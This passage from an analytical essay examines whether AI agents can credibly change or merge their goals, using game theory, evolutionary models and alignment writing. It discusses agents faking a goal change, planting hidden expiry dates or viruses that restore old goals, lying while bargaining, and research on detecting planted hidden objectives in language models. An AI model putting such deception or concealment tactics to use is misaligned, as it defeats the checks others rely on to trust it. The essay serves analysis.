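- The agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life better overall. Gauthier later moved to this principle. Parfit replied that ignoring an earlier threat might have saved the victim's life, and a rescue party might just have landed. Refusing the coconut would still count as rational, although it would now be a pointless death.
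- The disposition must be benefiting the agent at the time of the act. This allows the victim to hand over the coconut, but it also allows the driver to keep her money once she is home, unless being trustworthy is still useful to her for some other deal.

These principles can disagree about a merger. Suppose B has permanently changed its goal and will cooperate whatever A does. Leaving B's share alone is rational by the second principle, because A gets 3 units, compared with 1 if it had never changed. It isn't rational by the third, because A would now get one more unit without its new disposition.

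Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit answered that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the actions are unwelcome side effects. His answer is more convincing for burning the manuscripts, which helps nobody, than for a merger, where A's restraint is what B wanted from the deal. But that explains only why B should want A to keep its side. Once B has delivered, A gains nothing more from its restraint.

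Gauthier also argued that people who accept his view do better. But a belief can be useful without being true. As Parfit points out, Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality.

Much of this dispute disappears if A really changes its final goal. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit contrasts the Self-interest Theory with the Present-aim Theory, which in its simplest version says that people have most reason to do whatever will best achieve the aims they have now. By this standard, A's change is rational because it serves A's selfish goal, and A's later restraint is rational because it serves the compromise goal, whether or not it also serves the selfish one. A defender of the Self-interest Theory could still call the restraint irrational, but an agent that no longer has the selfish goal would have no reason to act on that criticism.

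A change of goals also doesn't require self-deception. Parfit imagines people paying hypnotists to convince them that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. The hypnotists would also have to make them forget the treatment, since nobody could keep a belief while remembering that they had acquired it only because it benefited them. But A can remember why it adopted the compromise goal and still pursue it, because a goal isn't a claim that evidence could undermine.

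### Would the agent go back?

Once B has permanently changed, A would do better by its old goal if it went back, because raiding would get it 4 units instead of 3. But going back would lower the two machines' average, so it would be a mistake under the equal-weight compromise goal. An agent that has really changed therefore has no reason to go back, but one that only pretended to change would start raiding.

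But A is still selfish when it chooses how to change, and it would most like a change that expires once B can no longer respond. Parfit raised the same problem for the argument that people should become trustworthy, because it might be even better for them to seem trustworthy and remain self-interested. Gauthier answered that people are too easy to read for this to work reliably. Suppose A could hide an expiry date in its program, and B had a probability q of missing it. A would get 4 units if B missed it and 1 if B found it, for an average of 1 + 3q. This is more than the 3 units from an honest change only if q is above 2/3.

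It is less clear whether A needs a new goal at all. Sen's players keep their true preferences and follow a rule, and according to Peacock, Sen denies that everything a person chooses must serve some goal of theirs. That may well be true of people, but it is less likely to be true of a machine that chooses by ranking results. If A's selfish ranking still decides whether to keep following the rule, A will drop the rule once it has collected the gains. If that ranking no longer decides anything, A has in effect changed its goal. A could keep its selfish goal and still be reliable if something prevented it from dropping the rule, but that would be a commitment rather than a change of goal.

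If A is selfish, it has reason to make the smallest change that will get machine B to cooperate, and to change its final goals only if B won't settle for less. Kate's devotion to her books makes her work rewarding, but it also makes her overwork. A compromise goal would have side effects too. It would lead A to give up energy for B's sake even in situations that the two never discussed and where A gets nothing in return. A would give up much less by following a rule against raiding B's share.

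## Does competition favour agents that give up selfish goals?

Machine A has a reason to give up its selfish goal only if B will respond to the change. But less selfish goals could become common even if no agent chose to adopt them. Suppose developers release thousands of machines with different goals, and the machines that collect the most energy build the most copies of themselves. After many rounds of copying, most machines will have the goals of those that collected energy fastest.

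A goal can give agents a competitive advantage even if other agents have no reason to adopt it. For example, a machine whose only goal is to stay charged has no reason to adopt the goal of copying itself, though machines with that goal will soon outnumber machines like it.

Economists study this kind of competition with models in which individuals inherit their preferences and act on them, but reproduce according to their material payoffs. Their preferences may not depend on those payoffs. For example, someone who loves fairness acts fairly, but how many children she can raise depends on how much food she gets.

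### When others can see an agent's goals

Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example in which two people fish in one lake. If one makes an effort of x and the other an effort of y, the first gets a payoff of

(10 − y/2)x − x².

When one person fishes more, fewer fish are left, so the other gets less for the same effort. If each maximizes their own payoff, both choose an effort of 4 and each gets 16.

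Now a spiteful newcomer arrives who maximizes their own payoff minus half of the other person's. Each can see what the other wants. The newcomer fishes harder, at 4.52, and the ordinary fisher cuts back to 3.87 because the lake now yields less. The newcomer gets 16.02 and the ordinary fisher 14.98. While spiteful people are rare, they nearly always meet ordinary ones, so they average slightly more than 16 and their numbers grow. They don't take over, because two spiteful people get only 14.81 each when they meet, and their advantage disappears once they make up about 13% of the population.

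A newcomer with an equal-weight compromise goal, who wanted the largest total for both people, would choose an effort of 2.86. The ordinary fisher would respond by increasing theirs to 4.29, and the newcomer would get only 14.29.

Alger reports a result by Heifetz and colleagues that covers a wide class of games like this one. When preferences are visible, some other preference can invade a population of pure payoff-maximizers. Simple selfishness is then unstable, but the preference that spreads may be spite rather than concern for others.

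*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) reaches a conclusion that sounds more hopeful. In its model, people play a two-person game with random partners, and they may see each other's preferences always, never or with some probability in between. If they always see them, any stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players couldn't get more on average by playing differently. The two results are compatible. Two people who each chose an effort of 3.33 would get 16.67, so the mixture of spiteful and ordinary fishers isn't efficient and, by this result, can't be stable. But the result doesn't guarantee that a population will ever reach a stable outcome.

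The prisoner's dilemma between machines A and B shows how cooperation could enter a selfish population. Suppose a share s of the machines use the assurance ranking, so they cooperate with each other and raid everyone else. They average

3s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 + 2s,

while selfish machines get 1. Even a few such machines do better than the selfish ones, and their advantage increases as they spread.

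Once selfish machines are gone, though, machines that cooperate with everyone do as well as those that check first. If these unconditional cooperators become common, by chance or because checking uses resources, a selfish newcomer can exploit them. When they make up a share u of the population, the newcomer averages 1 + 3u units, which is more than the 3 units everyone else gets if u is above 2/3.

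Disguise makes it harder for cooperation to start. If a selfish machine passes as a cooperator with probability f, machines that check will spread only if their share of the population is above f/(2(1 − f)). Machines that check need about 6% of the population when one disguise in ten works, and 50% when half work. They can't spread at all when two-thirds or more work.

Dekel and colleagues found that if nobody can see anyone's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own action. Every strict equilibrium, in which either player would get a lower payoff by changing, is stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both machines to raid, and it is strict. Cooperators then get one unit less than selfish machines, however many cooperators there are. A would also lose one unit by changing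 its goal when B can't read its program, so neither competition nor A's own reasons favour the change in this case.

### When like meets like

Cooperation can spread among agents with hidden goals if they tend to meet others with the same goals. Alger and Weibull (2013) proved this in *Homo Moralis* for a large population whose members meet in pairs. They assumed that each member knows how common each preference is but not which preferences their partner has.

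They measure the tendency to meet one's own kind with an index of assortativity. The index is the chance that someone with the usual preferences meets another person with those preferences, minus the chance that someone with a rare alternative meets a person with the usual preferences, as the alternative becomes vanishingly rare. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own kind. An earlier version of the paper, *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012), calculates the index for several cases. It is 1/2 for full siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents. For business graduates who learn their values at school, it equals the share who go into partnership with a former schoolmate, if the rest find partners at random.

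The preferences that resist invasion mix two aims:

(1 − k) × (my payoff, given what the other does) + k × (my payoff if the other did the same as me).

Alger and Weibull call k the degree of morality. Their main result is that the stable degree equals the index of assortativity. The proof requires technical conditions, such as a single best response in certain situations, and other preferences can do equally well if they lead to the same behavior. But pure selfishness generally loses when the index is above zero and people's payoffs depend on one another's actions.

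Under this formula, cooperating is the better choice in A and B's prisoner's dilemma if k is above 1/3. Counting energy gives the same threshold. Suppose the index is 1/2, and a few cooperators appear among selfish machines. Each cooperator meets another cooperator half the time, so it averages ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. The selfish machines nearly always meet each other and get 1. At an index of 1/3, both kinds would get 1.

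Yet a selfish machine may have no reason to join the cooperators. If machines meet their own kind because they come from the same developer, a machine that changes its goal keeps the same partners. Nearly all of those partners are selfish, so its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The cooperators would outnumber the selfish machines without any selfish machine changing its goal. A selfish machine would have a reason to change only if its new goal brought it new partners, as it might if a matching service sorted machines by their current goals.

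This kind of morality isn't an impersonal goal either. Both terms in the formula measure "my payoff", and neither gives weight to the partner's energy. Someone with these preferences, whom Alger and Weibull call a homo moralis, still has an indexical goal but evaluates actions differently.

The difference from a merger is clearest when two machines should do different things. Alger and Weibull discuss a game, suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, that can be described as a choice between two jobs. Suppose each machine gets 0.5 if both do the first job and nothing if both do the second. If they split the jobs, the one doing the first gets 2 and the other gets 1. Two machines with k equal to 1 each look for the best rule for both to follow. They choose the first job with a probability of 0.6 and average 0.9 each. A merged agent would assign one machine to each job, for an average of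 1.5. The moral machines could match this by drawing lots first, but they would need to agree on that procedure.

Alger and Weibull also expect the same individual to be more moral in some kinds of interaction than in others. Machines might treat others from the same developer almost as partners and remain selfish toward everyone else. If A and B come from different developers and meet only by chance, the index for their dealings is zero, and a machine that cares about the other has no advantage in this model.

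### Competition at the edge of survival

The economists' individuals never choose their preferences, but advanced AIs might. Miller and colleagues consider what would happen if AGIs could rewrite their utility functions to influence one another, and those that did it less well died. They define an environment as hyper-competitive if it meets four conditions:

- Many AGIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
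- An AGI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbors dies.
- Every AGI has the same technology.
- The AGIs don't coordinate to reduce competition.

In the model, each AGI plays a game resembling the prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen partner every day. The two can reliably agree to cooperate only by showing that intention in their utility functions, and each intends to cooperate only if the other shows the same intention. Let p be the share of an AGI's utility function that it devotes to influencing others, which leaves 1 − p for everything else it wants. An AGI with a higher p gains more resources.

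If every AGI has a p of 0.50, one that raises it to 0.51 becomes a slightly more attractive ally and collects slightly more. The others must raise theirs too or die. The same pressure then applies at 0.51, so p rises toward 1. Miller and colleagues compare this to a famine in which a wizard promises to save the 70% of a city's people who injure themselves the most. Nearly everyone ends up either accepting death or injuring themselves almost to death.

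At first, an AGI may have a good reason to raise p. A paperclip maximizer that survives with half its original goal can make more paperclips than one that keeps the whole goal and dies. But competition can push p beyond the point where raising it leads to more paperclips. Suppose an AGI has 100 units of energy and could turn all of them into paperclips today. If it instead competed for 10 units a day and could spare only 0.1% of them for paperclips, it would need 10,000 days to make as many. It might reasonably prefer to make its paperclips now and die, leaving the universe to AGIs that chose to keep competing.

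Miller and colleagues think the AGIs might escape this competition by agreeing to cap p well below 1. Each would fear that the others were cheating, but cheating would be hard to hide because an AGI gains from changing its goals only if another agent can see the change. Still, a paperclip maximizer that had promised to keep at least half its weight on paperclips could break the promise in a way that only one neighbor could observe.

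A merger is another form of coordination, so the argument applies only where mergers are rare or don't reduce competition. This is a serious restriction, because AGIs that can prove their goals to an ally could use the same ability to merge. But mergers might only make the competitors larger, if the merged agents then fought one another under the same conditions.

Miller and colleagues suggest that hyper-competitive AGIs might converge on a single utility function optimized for survival, though they stress that this may not happen. The best function near a black hole could differ from the best one between galaxies. It could also depend on what other AGIs want. An aggressive AGI does well among passive ones, but two aggressive AGIs waste resources fighting, so a population might settle into a mixture of both.

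Even if all the AGIs ended up with the same survival goal, they wouldn't necessarily be allies, because "my survival" refers to a different agent in each program. Miller and colleagues note that converging on a shared value, such as paperclips, would make cooperation easier, but converging on rival goals, such as individual survival, would impede it. Extreme competition might therefore remove the goals that agents could easily combine and leave a selfish one that is hard to merge.

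The paper's opening story ends differently, with most of its AGIs adopting a little of everyone else's concerns so that others will trust them. Which ending is more likely depends on what allies demand. If B will cooperate only with agents that value machine B's energy, competition favours concern for others. If B asks only for reliability, a goal such as "I keep my agreements" is enough, and that goal still refers to the agent itself.

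### Do agents that can merge outgrow the rest?

Dai's method for merging requires values that another agent can read and put into a weighted sum. This is hard for a neural network, because its developers train a huge collection of numbers and never write its values down as a formula. If part of each network scores possible outcomes, two networks could perhaps train a successor to maximize a weighted average of their scores. They would have to understand those parts well enough to compare the scales, because otherwise a network that multiplied all its scores by 100 would dominate the average.

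A neural network's values could be so mixed up with its knowledge and skills that nobody could separate them, and the problem might get worse as the network became more capable. Some writers on AI reply that competition would then favour AIs designed with cleanly separable values. If they were nearly as capable as other AIs, they could merge, waste less on conflict and outgrow their rivals.

The earlier bargaining example gives a rough idea of what "nearly" means. Machines that merged kept 49 units each, while machines that traded kept 45. If both kinds put all their energy into growth, and the same ratio applied in every round, the merging machines would be about 2.3 times as large as the traders after ten rounds. They would still grow faster than the traders if separable values made them up to 8% less productive. But if better contracts let the traders keep 48 units each, even a 3% loss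 of productivity would make the merging machines grow more slowly.

No one knows how large the handicap would be for advanced AI. The benefit may also be smaller than this comparison suggests, because AIs whose values are hard to separate from the rest of their networks could still negotiate a compromise and train a successor from scratch.

This kind of competition would probably favour simple goals as well as separable ones. Two paperclip makers can describe their goals to each other more easily than two agents that care about friendship, fairness and art. But a simple goal can be selfish, since "energy for machine A" is as simple as "paperclips".

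Falling behind doesn't necessarily give a selfish machine a reason to merge. If it identifies itself by its goals, it may prefer a shrinking share of the energy to any merger. Such machines would become rare because others outgrew them, but refusing to merge might still be the right choice for the last one, given its own goal.

### What competition might leave behind

Competition doesn't always produce a single winning type. Many species of plankton compete for the same light and nutrients in the same water, yet none has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, its enemies have more to gain from specializing against it. An organism also has a limited supply of energy, so it can't be the best at everything. AIs could remain diverse for similar reasons.

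Some researchers suggest that competing AIs could develop values like human kindness and loyalty. Humans evolved under intense competition, and groups whose members helped one another and punished cheats often did better than groups that didn't. The same might happen among AIs if they had roughly equal power, met repeatedly and remembered how others had behaved. An AI stronger than all the rest combined would gain much less from cooperating.

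Critics reply that competition rewards cooperative behaviour, which a capable agent can produce without valuing anyone else. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't calculate the consequences of every theft. A machine that could might cooperate with another agent only while doing so served its own goals. Competition can favour a machine that cares about its partner over one that only calculates if the partner can tell them apart, or if the calculating machine sometimes betrays the partner and suffers for it, but not otherwise.

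The speaker in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, thinks the hardest version of the problem is that good values may be inherently disadvantaged in competition. A merged agent could be disadvantaged in this way if its goal required it to spend energy on its beneficiaries. Suppose it uses 2% of its energy in each round to keep the old machines A and B charged, while a rival with no beneficiaries puts all its energy into growth. After 100 rounds, the rival will be about 7.5 times as large. An agent that only wanted machine A to have as much energy as possible in the end could avoid this by growing first and giving A the energy later, but this wouldn't work for an agent that wanted A to stay charged every day.

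Competition can also continue inside a merged agent that runs as many copies. Some writers compare the danger to cancer, in which cells multiply at the expense of the body. If one copy in a million develops an error that makes its descendants double in number relative to all the others each generation, they will make up half the population after about 20 generations. To prevent this, the merged agent has to keep checking its copies, which uses up some of what the merger saved. In the bargaining example, merging saved 8 units compared with trade, so if checking took more than that, A and B would have done better to stay separate and trade.

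## Can the change be verified, and will it last?

A selfish agent gains by changing its goal only if its partner believes the change is real. In the prisoner's dilemma, machine A gets 3 units if both agents change, and 4 if B changes while A only pretends to. Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent would do better to fake a change than to make one, because a real change will sometimes lead it to act against its old goal.

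B can follow the same reasoning. If it can't check A's goal, it should expect A to pretend to have changed it, so B will keep its own goal and go on raiding. A therefore needs the change to be verifiable as much as B does. Miller and colleagues predict that agents with very different final goals will look for ways to make a change of goals believable, and that many will adopt goals that others can easily verify.

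The proof doesn't have to be perfect, but it must be more reliable when a successful fake would gain more. In the earlier example of a hidden expiry date, faking was A's best choice only if B had more than a two-thirds chance of missing it. A successful fake is worth more in a merger, because the partner may hand over everything it owns and never get another chance to retaliate. Suppose a successful fake gets A a total of T units, a detected fake gets it 1, and honesty gets it 3. Faking is then A's best choice only if the chance of success is above 2/(T − 1). If T is 21, B would have to catch at least nine fakes in ten to make honesty A's best choice, and if T is 201, at least 99 in a hundred.

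### Showing the program

A can prove the change most directly by showing B its source code. This works if B can understand the code, if A really runs the code it shows, and if nothing outside the code will change it later.

A commenter on cousin_it's post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argued that an agent can fake any source code it sends, and that proof gets harder as both agents become more advanced. The commenter had once concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, but admitted that this was too strong. Cousin_it replied that war wastes resources, and that superintelligent agents should find some way to avoid a loss they can both foresee. This reply gives agents a reason to look for a method of proof but doesn't provide one.

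B can also be misled when the code A shows it is genuine. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that an agent might secretly change something in its surroundings before it opens itself to inspection. For example, A could leave a dormant program in the power station that will restore A's old goal a year later. B could read all of A's code and not find that program.

Openness can also hurt an agent. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they can't tell which it is, they only raid the fields. An agent that can lie can't convince them of anything, so they always raid. An agent that can't lie will tell them when its castle is strong, so they can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time.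 If a raid is a loss of 2 and losing the castle is a loss of 10, the agent that can lie loses 2 on average and the one that can't loses 5. A might likewise give up useful secrets by showing B its whole program.

Miller and colleagues suggest that a community of agents could instead agree on a program that examines each member's code and reports only its utility function. This would protect A's other secrets. B would still have to trust the program and know that A had submitted the code it really runs.

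Once agents have such a program, refusing to use it may make them look untrustworthy. Miller and colleagues compare this to a truth-telling spell that people could cast on themselves before a first date or a criminal trial. If everyone knew about the spell, anyone who didn't cast it would seem less trustworthy than if the spell had never existed.

B could also judge A by its conduct, since an agent's choices tend to show what it wants. But past conduct is weaker evidence if the agent can rewrite its goals, and weaker still if the stakes are rising. Leskelä notes that most agents would prefer to be honest while little is at stake, whatever they intend to do later, so a long record of keeping small promises is little evidence of how A would behave in a merger.

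### Building a new agent under supervision

Tim Freeman proposed a way for A to prove to B that it runs a certain program without B having to inspect A. A and B both watch the construction of a replacement for A and confirm that it runs the program. A then gives the replacement all its resources and shuts down. Dai called this secure joint construction and applied it to mergers, in which A and B both give all their resources to a single new agent, M, and shut down.

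The handover is the most dangerous moment. Cousin_it described two AIs that bargain over a design, build the new AI in a place they both monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut down. A commenter objected that either AI could cheat when it was time to shut down.

Suppose A has transferred its resources and B hasn't. If M pursues the compromise goal, it leaves B's share alone while B raids, so machine A gets 0 and machine B gets 4. A and B can prevent this by giving M a fallback. If only A has transferred its resources, M acts as A would have, and if only B has, M acts as B would have. M pursues the compromise goal only once it has received both sides' resources. If B now holds back, M fights, and machine B gets 1 unit instead of 3.

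For selfish agents, the fallback must use the same fixed references as the compromise goal. Otherwise M would respond to B's cheating by collecting energy for itself.

M must also be able to tell when the transfer is complete. If B kept a hidden battery or a spare copy of its program, M might start cooperating with an opponent that could still attack. So A and B would each have to monitor everything the other owns, as well as the construction site, which would be very hard if they were light-years apart.

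Watching M being built proves what M wants, but not what A and B wanted before. While bargaining, A could exaggerate how much energy it needs or how well it would do in a war, and M would then faithfully carry out a compromise based on a lie. To guard against this, B might examine records of how A's developers trained it, or offer better terms if A proves its claims.

Joint construction may give B the most convincing proof, but it also requires A to shut down, which rules it out for an agent that identifies with the process now running. If such an agent rewrote its own goal instead, B would have to search an old machine with a long history rather than watch a new one being built from the beginning.

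### When nobody can read the goal

These methods assume that anyone who has an agent's program can find its goal there. Leskelä observed that this assumption suited early discussions of AI safety, which often imagined advanced systems with elegant designs and compact utility functions. Neural networks may instead be as opaque to one another as human brains are to other humans. They could be worse than people at judging one another's honesty, since humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life.

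*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise argues that only narrow agents and conventional software can exchange utility functions or source code. It suggests that agents built on language models could instead make commitments about their values, covering both the outcomes they care about and the norms they will follow. B would still have to find out whether A held the values it stated, and the paper leaves open how to assess an AI negotiator's integrity.

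Supervising the construction doesn't solve this problem. A and B could train a new neural network together and agree on every example and reward, yet still not know what goal the training had produced.

Researchers can detect some hidden goals in neural networks under favourable conditions. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted three objectives in each of two language models. These included promoting a fictional dessert brand and arguing for Ptolemaic epicycles, the discarded theory that planets move in small circles around points on larger ones. The researchers looked for internal activity that a reference built from other models couldn't account for. When they suppressed the activity they had linked to an objective, the models stopped expressing that objective. But the researchers had planted the objectives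 themselves and had transcripts in which the models pursued them. If A kept its old goal dormant until after the merger, B would have no such transcripts.

Another approach is to ask the model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes how to train language models to report their own hidden objectives. The tests put the models under pressure to hide these objectives, for example by giving them an innocent decoy objective to confess to instead. However, the hidden objectives came from the models' instructions, and a goal learned in training may be harder to report. B would also need to know who had trained A to confess, because if A controlled its own training, it could train itself to confess only to the decoy.

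Leskelä considers a solution that would take more resources, in which several agents build an arbitrator far more capable than any of them, only to judge whether an agent means what it promises. Since all the agents would watch the construction, none could easily bias the arbitrator in secret. But its advantage over them might have to be enormous. Leskelä points out that human researchers still can't explain most of what goes on in a worm with 302 neurons. That comparison may be too pessimistic, because researchers have the worm's wiring diagram without the strengths of its connections, and an AI could hand over both kinds of information about itself.

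The arbitrator would also have to grow as the agents grew. In the earlier energy example, merging saved only 8 units compared with trade, so an arbitrator that used more than that would make the merger pointless. Leskelä suggests that this resource use might be temporary, because agents may need the arbitrator less once they have made most of their valuable deals.

An easier alternative is to rely on existing trust. If A can understand B because they share many components, and B trusts a third agent, C, because B and C have a shared history, then A and C can use B to verify their agreements. Longer chains of trust would be less reliable. If each link has a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, a chain of five links has a 59% chance of being sound.

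*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) avoids the need to read an agent's goals by checking each action against a contract before the action runs. This restricts what the agent does regardless of its goals, so it is a form of commitment.

### A second change of goals

Even if A has really changed, its new goal may not last. For example, Miller and colleagues' paperclip maker, which merged with a thumbtack maker and later agreed to abolish paperclips, could lose its new goal. In a hypothetical illustration, the compromise score is the average of the number of paperclips and the number of thumbtacks.

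| Situation | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Compromise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two makers stay separate | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| They adopt the compromise goal | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| They fight a stronger AI that hates paperclips | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| They adopt that AI's goal | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The first deal raises the number of paperclips from 40 to 60. But when the stronger AI threatens war, the alliance surrenders, because surrender is worth 50 under the compromise goal and war is worth 20. The original paperclip maker would have preferred war, which would at least have left 20 paperclips.

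Miller and colleagues guard against this with a clause in the new utility function that penalizes any later change that would be worse by the original goal. An agent with this clause would also refuse to delete it, since that would put paperclips at risk. If the agent adds a similar clause whenever it changes its goal, each new change has to be an improvement by every goal the agent has ever had.

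In the example, the clause saves 20 paperclips but loses the alliance 80 thumbtacks, because the alliance now has to fight. The stronger AI might respond to the clause by offering better terms, such as 25 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks, but an AI that hated paperclips enough would choose war.

The thumbtack maker's matching clause would matter for other offers. Suppose a stranger offered the alliance 150 paperclips to stop making thumbtacks. Accepting would raise the compromise score from 60 to 75, and the paperclip clause would allow it, but the thumbtack clause would block it.

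These vetoes make the agent less flexible as it merges with more partners. If a useful change has a 90% chance of getting past any one clause, and the chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of getting past ten. The agent might then have to turn down good offers or fight wars it should avoid given its current goal.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maker might go further and limit its future self's power to add new restrictions, because a restriction that protects thumbtacks could mean fewer paperclips. But the more its old goal controls later changes, the less a partner can trust the new one. In the extreme case, the old goal could determine every later change, including a return to paperclips. The thumbtack maker would then be dealing with an ordinary paperclip maker that had agreed to make thumbtacks for the time being.

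Machine A would face the same trade-off. Its clause would have to name machine A, because after the merger a ban on changes that are "worse for me" would protect M.

### A hidden return to the old goal

An agent could also arrange beforehand for the change to be undone. Miller and colleagues imagine a computer virus, hidden near the agent's code, that later restores the old goal against the changed agent's will.

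The agent may therefore fear what its earlier self did. In the story that opens the paper, an AI that has adopted humanity's welfare as part of its goal remembers nothing about a virus, but it can't rule out that its earlier self planted one and gave it false memories. It uses a lot of computing power to search for the virus, and briefly considers destroying itself so that it can't turn back into a paperclip maximizer.

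So a changed agent would help its partner search, though perhaps not as much as the partner would like. Suppose A and B have both adopted the equal-weight compromise goal, and there is a 10% chance that a virus will make A raid before B can respond. The raid would reduce their total energy from 6 units to 4, so the compromise goal justifies spending up to 0.2 units to remove the danger. B itself would lose 3 units, so its old goal would have justified spending up to 0.3. B might demand the more thorough search before agreeing to merge.

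Miller and colleagues count these precautions as a disadvantage of changing goals. The remaining suspicion is another disadvantage, because a partner that fears the agent may secretly return to its old goals will offer less in exchange for the change.

Other people's power over an agent can threaten the permanence of its new goal just as much. Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* discusses AIs whose makers can shut them down or alter how they function. Such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that nobody can correct, or that answers to different people. If A's makers can restore its old goal, A can't promise B that the new one will last. The makers could join the agreement, but then B would have to trust them too.

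### Can an agent trust its own successor?

B has to worry about whether A is honest, but A also has to predict what M, or its own rewritten self, will do. Cousin_it argued that this is much the same problem as dealing with another agent. In both cases, an agent has to decide whether something about as powerful and complex as itself will serve its utility function, without being able to fully understand how that thing will behave.

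Researchers call one version of this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem in logic. Roughly, an agent that acts only on what it can prove can't prove that its own proof system is reliable. It can therefore fully trust only successors that use weaker proof systems, so the systems get weaker with each successor. Cousin_it concluded that a good theory of cooperation between AIs would also explain how a single AI can safely modify itself, and that neither problem can be much easier than the other.

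A commenter pointed out that A has less to fear from its successor than B does. A builds the successor, so it can examine it in detail in a simulated environment, and nobody can deceive it with fake source code. B has to worry about deception as well as the complexity of the code. But A may still fail to work out everything that the code implies, so even if it is completely honest, it may be wrong about how its successor will behave and make a promise that the successor breaks.

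### Distrust between agents that share a goal

Suppose A and B have both changed successfully and now pursue exactly the same impersonal goal. In the discussion of Richard Ngo's post *distributed vs centralized agents*, Dai argued that such agents would coordinate easily because they would have no reason to lie to each other. Ngo replied that sharing values isn't the same as trusting each other.

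Ngo first gave the example of citizens who all hate a dictator but can't act together to remove him. Dai objected that the citizens don't really share a goal, because each would rather let the others take the risks. Ngo accepted this, but argued that agents with exactly the same goal could still face a prisoner's dilemma if their beliefs differed.

*The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*, which Ngo cited, describes two doctors who both want to save as many villagers as possible. The first is more than 99% sure that the villagers have malaria, and the second is equally sure that they have bird flu. Each doctor can take either 5,000 doses of medicine for the disease they think the villagers have or 10,000 doses for the other disease. The table shows what the village gets.

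| | Second doctor takes 10,000 malaria doses | Second doctor takes 5,000 bird flu doses |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor takes 10,000 bird flu doses** | 10,000 for each disease | 15,000 for bird flu only |
| **First doctor takes 5,000 malaria doses** | 15,000 for malaria only | 5,000 for each disease |

The first doctor thinks the bird flu medicine is almost certainly useless. Taking malaria medicine gives the village 5,000 more malaria doses, whatever the second doctor does. The second doctor reasons the same way in favor of bird flu medicine. So the village gets 5,000 doses of whichever medicine it needs, when it could have had 10,000. Neither doctor is selfish or lying about their goal.

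Two merged agents might be divided by their beliefs about each other. Ngo pointed out that an agent may be unsure whether the other really shares its values, and so may prefer to keep resources for itself. Suppose A is 90% sure that B's change was real, and expects that otherwise B would waste any energy it received on raiding. If B could do 5% more with a unit of energy than A could, giving it to B would be worth 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times as much to A as keeping it, so A keeps it. If B has the same doubt about A, it also keeps units that A could use better. The agents then lose some of the gain from changing, even if both changes were real.

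The agents could try to settle their differences by sharing evidence. Dai's definition of shared values requires the same prior probabilities as well as the same utility function, so two agents that share values should reach the same beliefs if they have all the same evidence. But A can rely on B's evidence only if it believes B is honest, and B's honesty is part of what A doubts. A single merged agent would avoid this problem because it would have only one set of beliefs.

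Ngo thought that separate agents could overcome their distrust if each also valued honesty for its own sake. His example was the honesty boxes in small towns, where sellers leave goods unguarded and trust customers to pay. Dai replied that self-interest can explain this, because a thief would risk a valuable reputation for a small item. Dai accepted that habits of honesty might explain some further cooperation among people, but doubted that the idea would help much when the stakes were large.

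## Can commitment replace a change of goals?

If B only needs machine A to stop raiding, B may not care what A wants. A could instead make a commitment, which binds its actions but leaves its selfish goal unchanged. A would then not have to decide whether a merged agent still counts as "me", and B would not have to search for hidden goals if it could be sure that the commitment was binding.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

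David Gauthier developed a version of this idea for people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximizer always does whatever best serves her own ends. A constrained maximizer may have equally selfish ends, but she keeps to a fair joint plan with people she expects to keep to it too. She acts like a straightforward maximizer with anyone else. Machines that were constrained maximizers would therefore behave like those with the assurance ranking, which cooperate with each other and raid everyone else.

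Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. He scaled the payoffs so that defecting alone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and cooperating alone 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer manages to exploit one of them. The expected payoffs are:

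constrained: 1/3 + r × p × 1/3 − (1 − r) × q × 1/3

straightforward: 1/3 + r × q × 2/3

Constrained maximizers do better than the rest of the population if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is the chance that two of them cooperate when they meet, q is the chance that one of them is exploited when meeting anyone else, and r is the fraction of the population that is constrained. In Gauthier's example, half the population is constrained, so p/q must exceed 3. If constrained maximizers cooperate in two-thirds of their meetings with each other and are exploited in one-fifth of their meetings with everyone else, p/q is 3.33, and they do slightly better than the rest, with an average payoff of 0.411 against 0.400. If only a quarter of the population is constrained, p/q must exceed 5.

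With the payoffs of machines A and B, the ratio has to exceed 1 + 1/(2r). That threshold is 2 when half the machines are constrained but 51 when one in a hundred is, so the first machines to bind themselves would need to be extremely good at recognizing each other. Franssen argued in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) that Gauthier's reasoning covers only a single rational agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Two rational agents who face each other would both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

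The main objection to Gauthier is Parfit's point about trustworthiness, that a selfish agent would rather look constrained than be constrained. Suppose half the machines are constrained and p is two-thirds. A raider does better than a constrained machine if it can fool constrained machines more than a third of the time. The constrained machines might respond by trusting fewer strangers, but that would lower p and make constraint even less advantageous.

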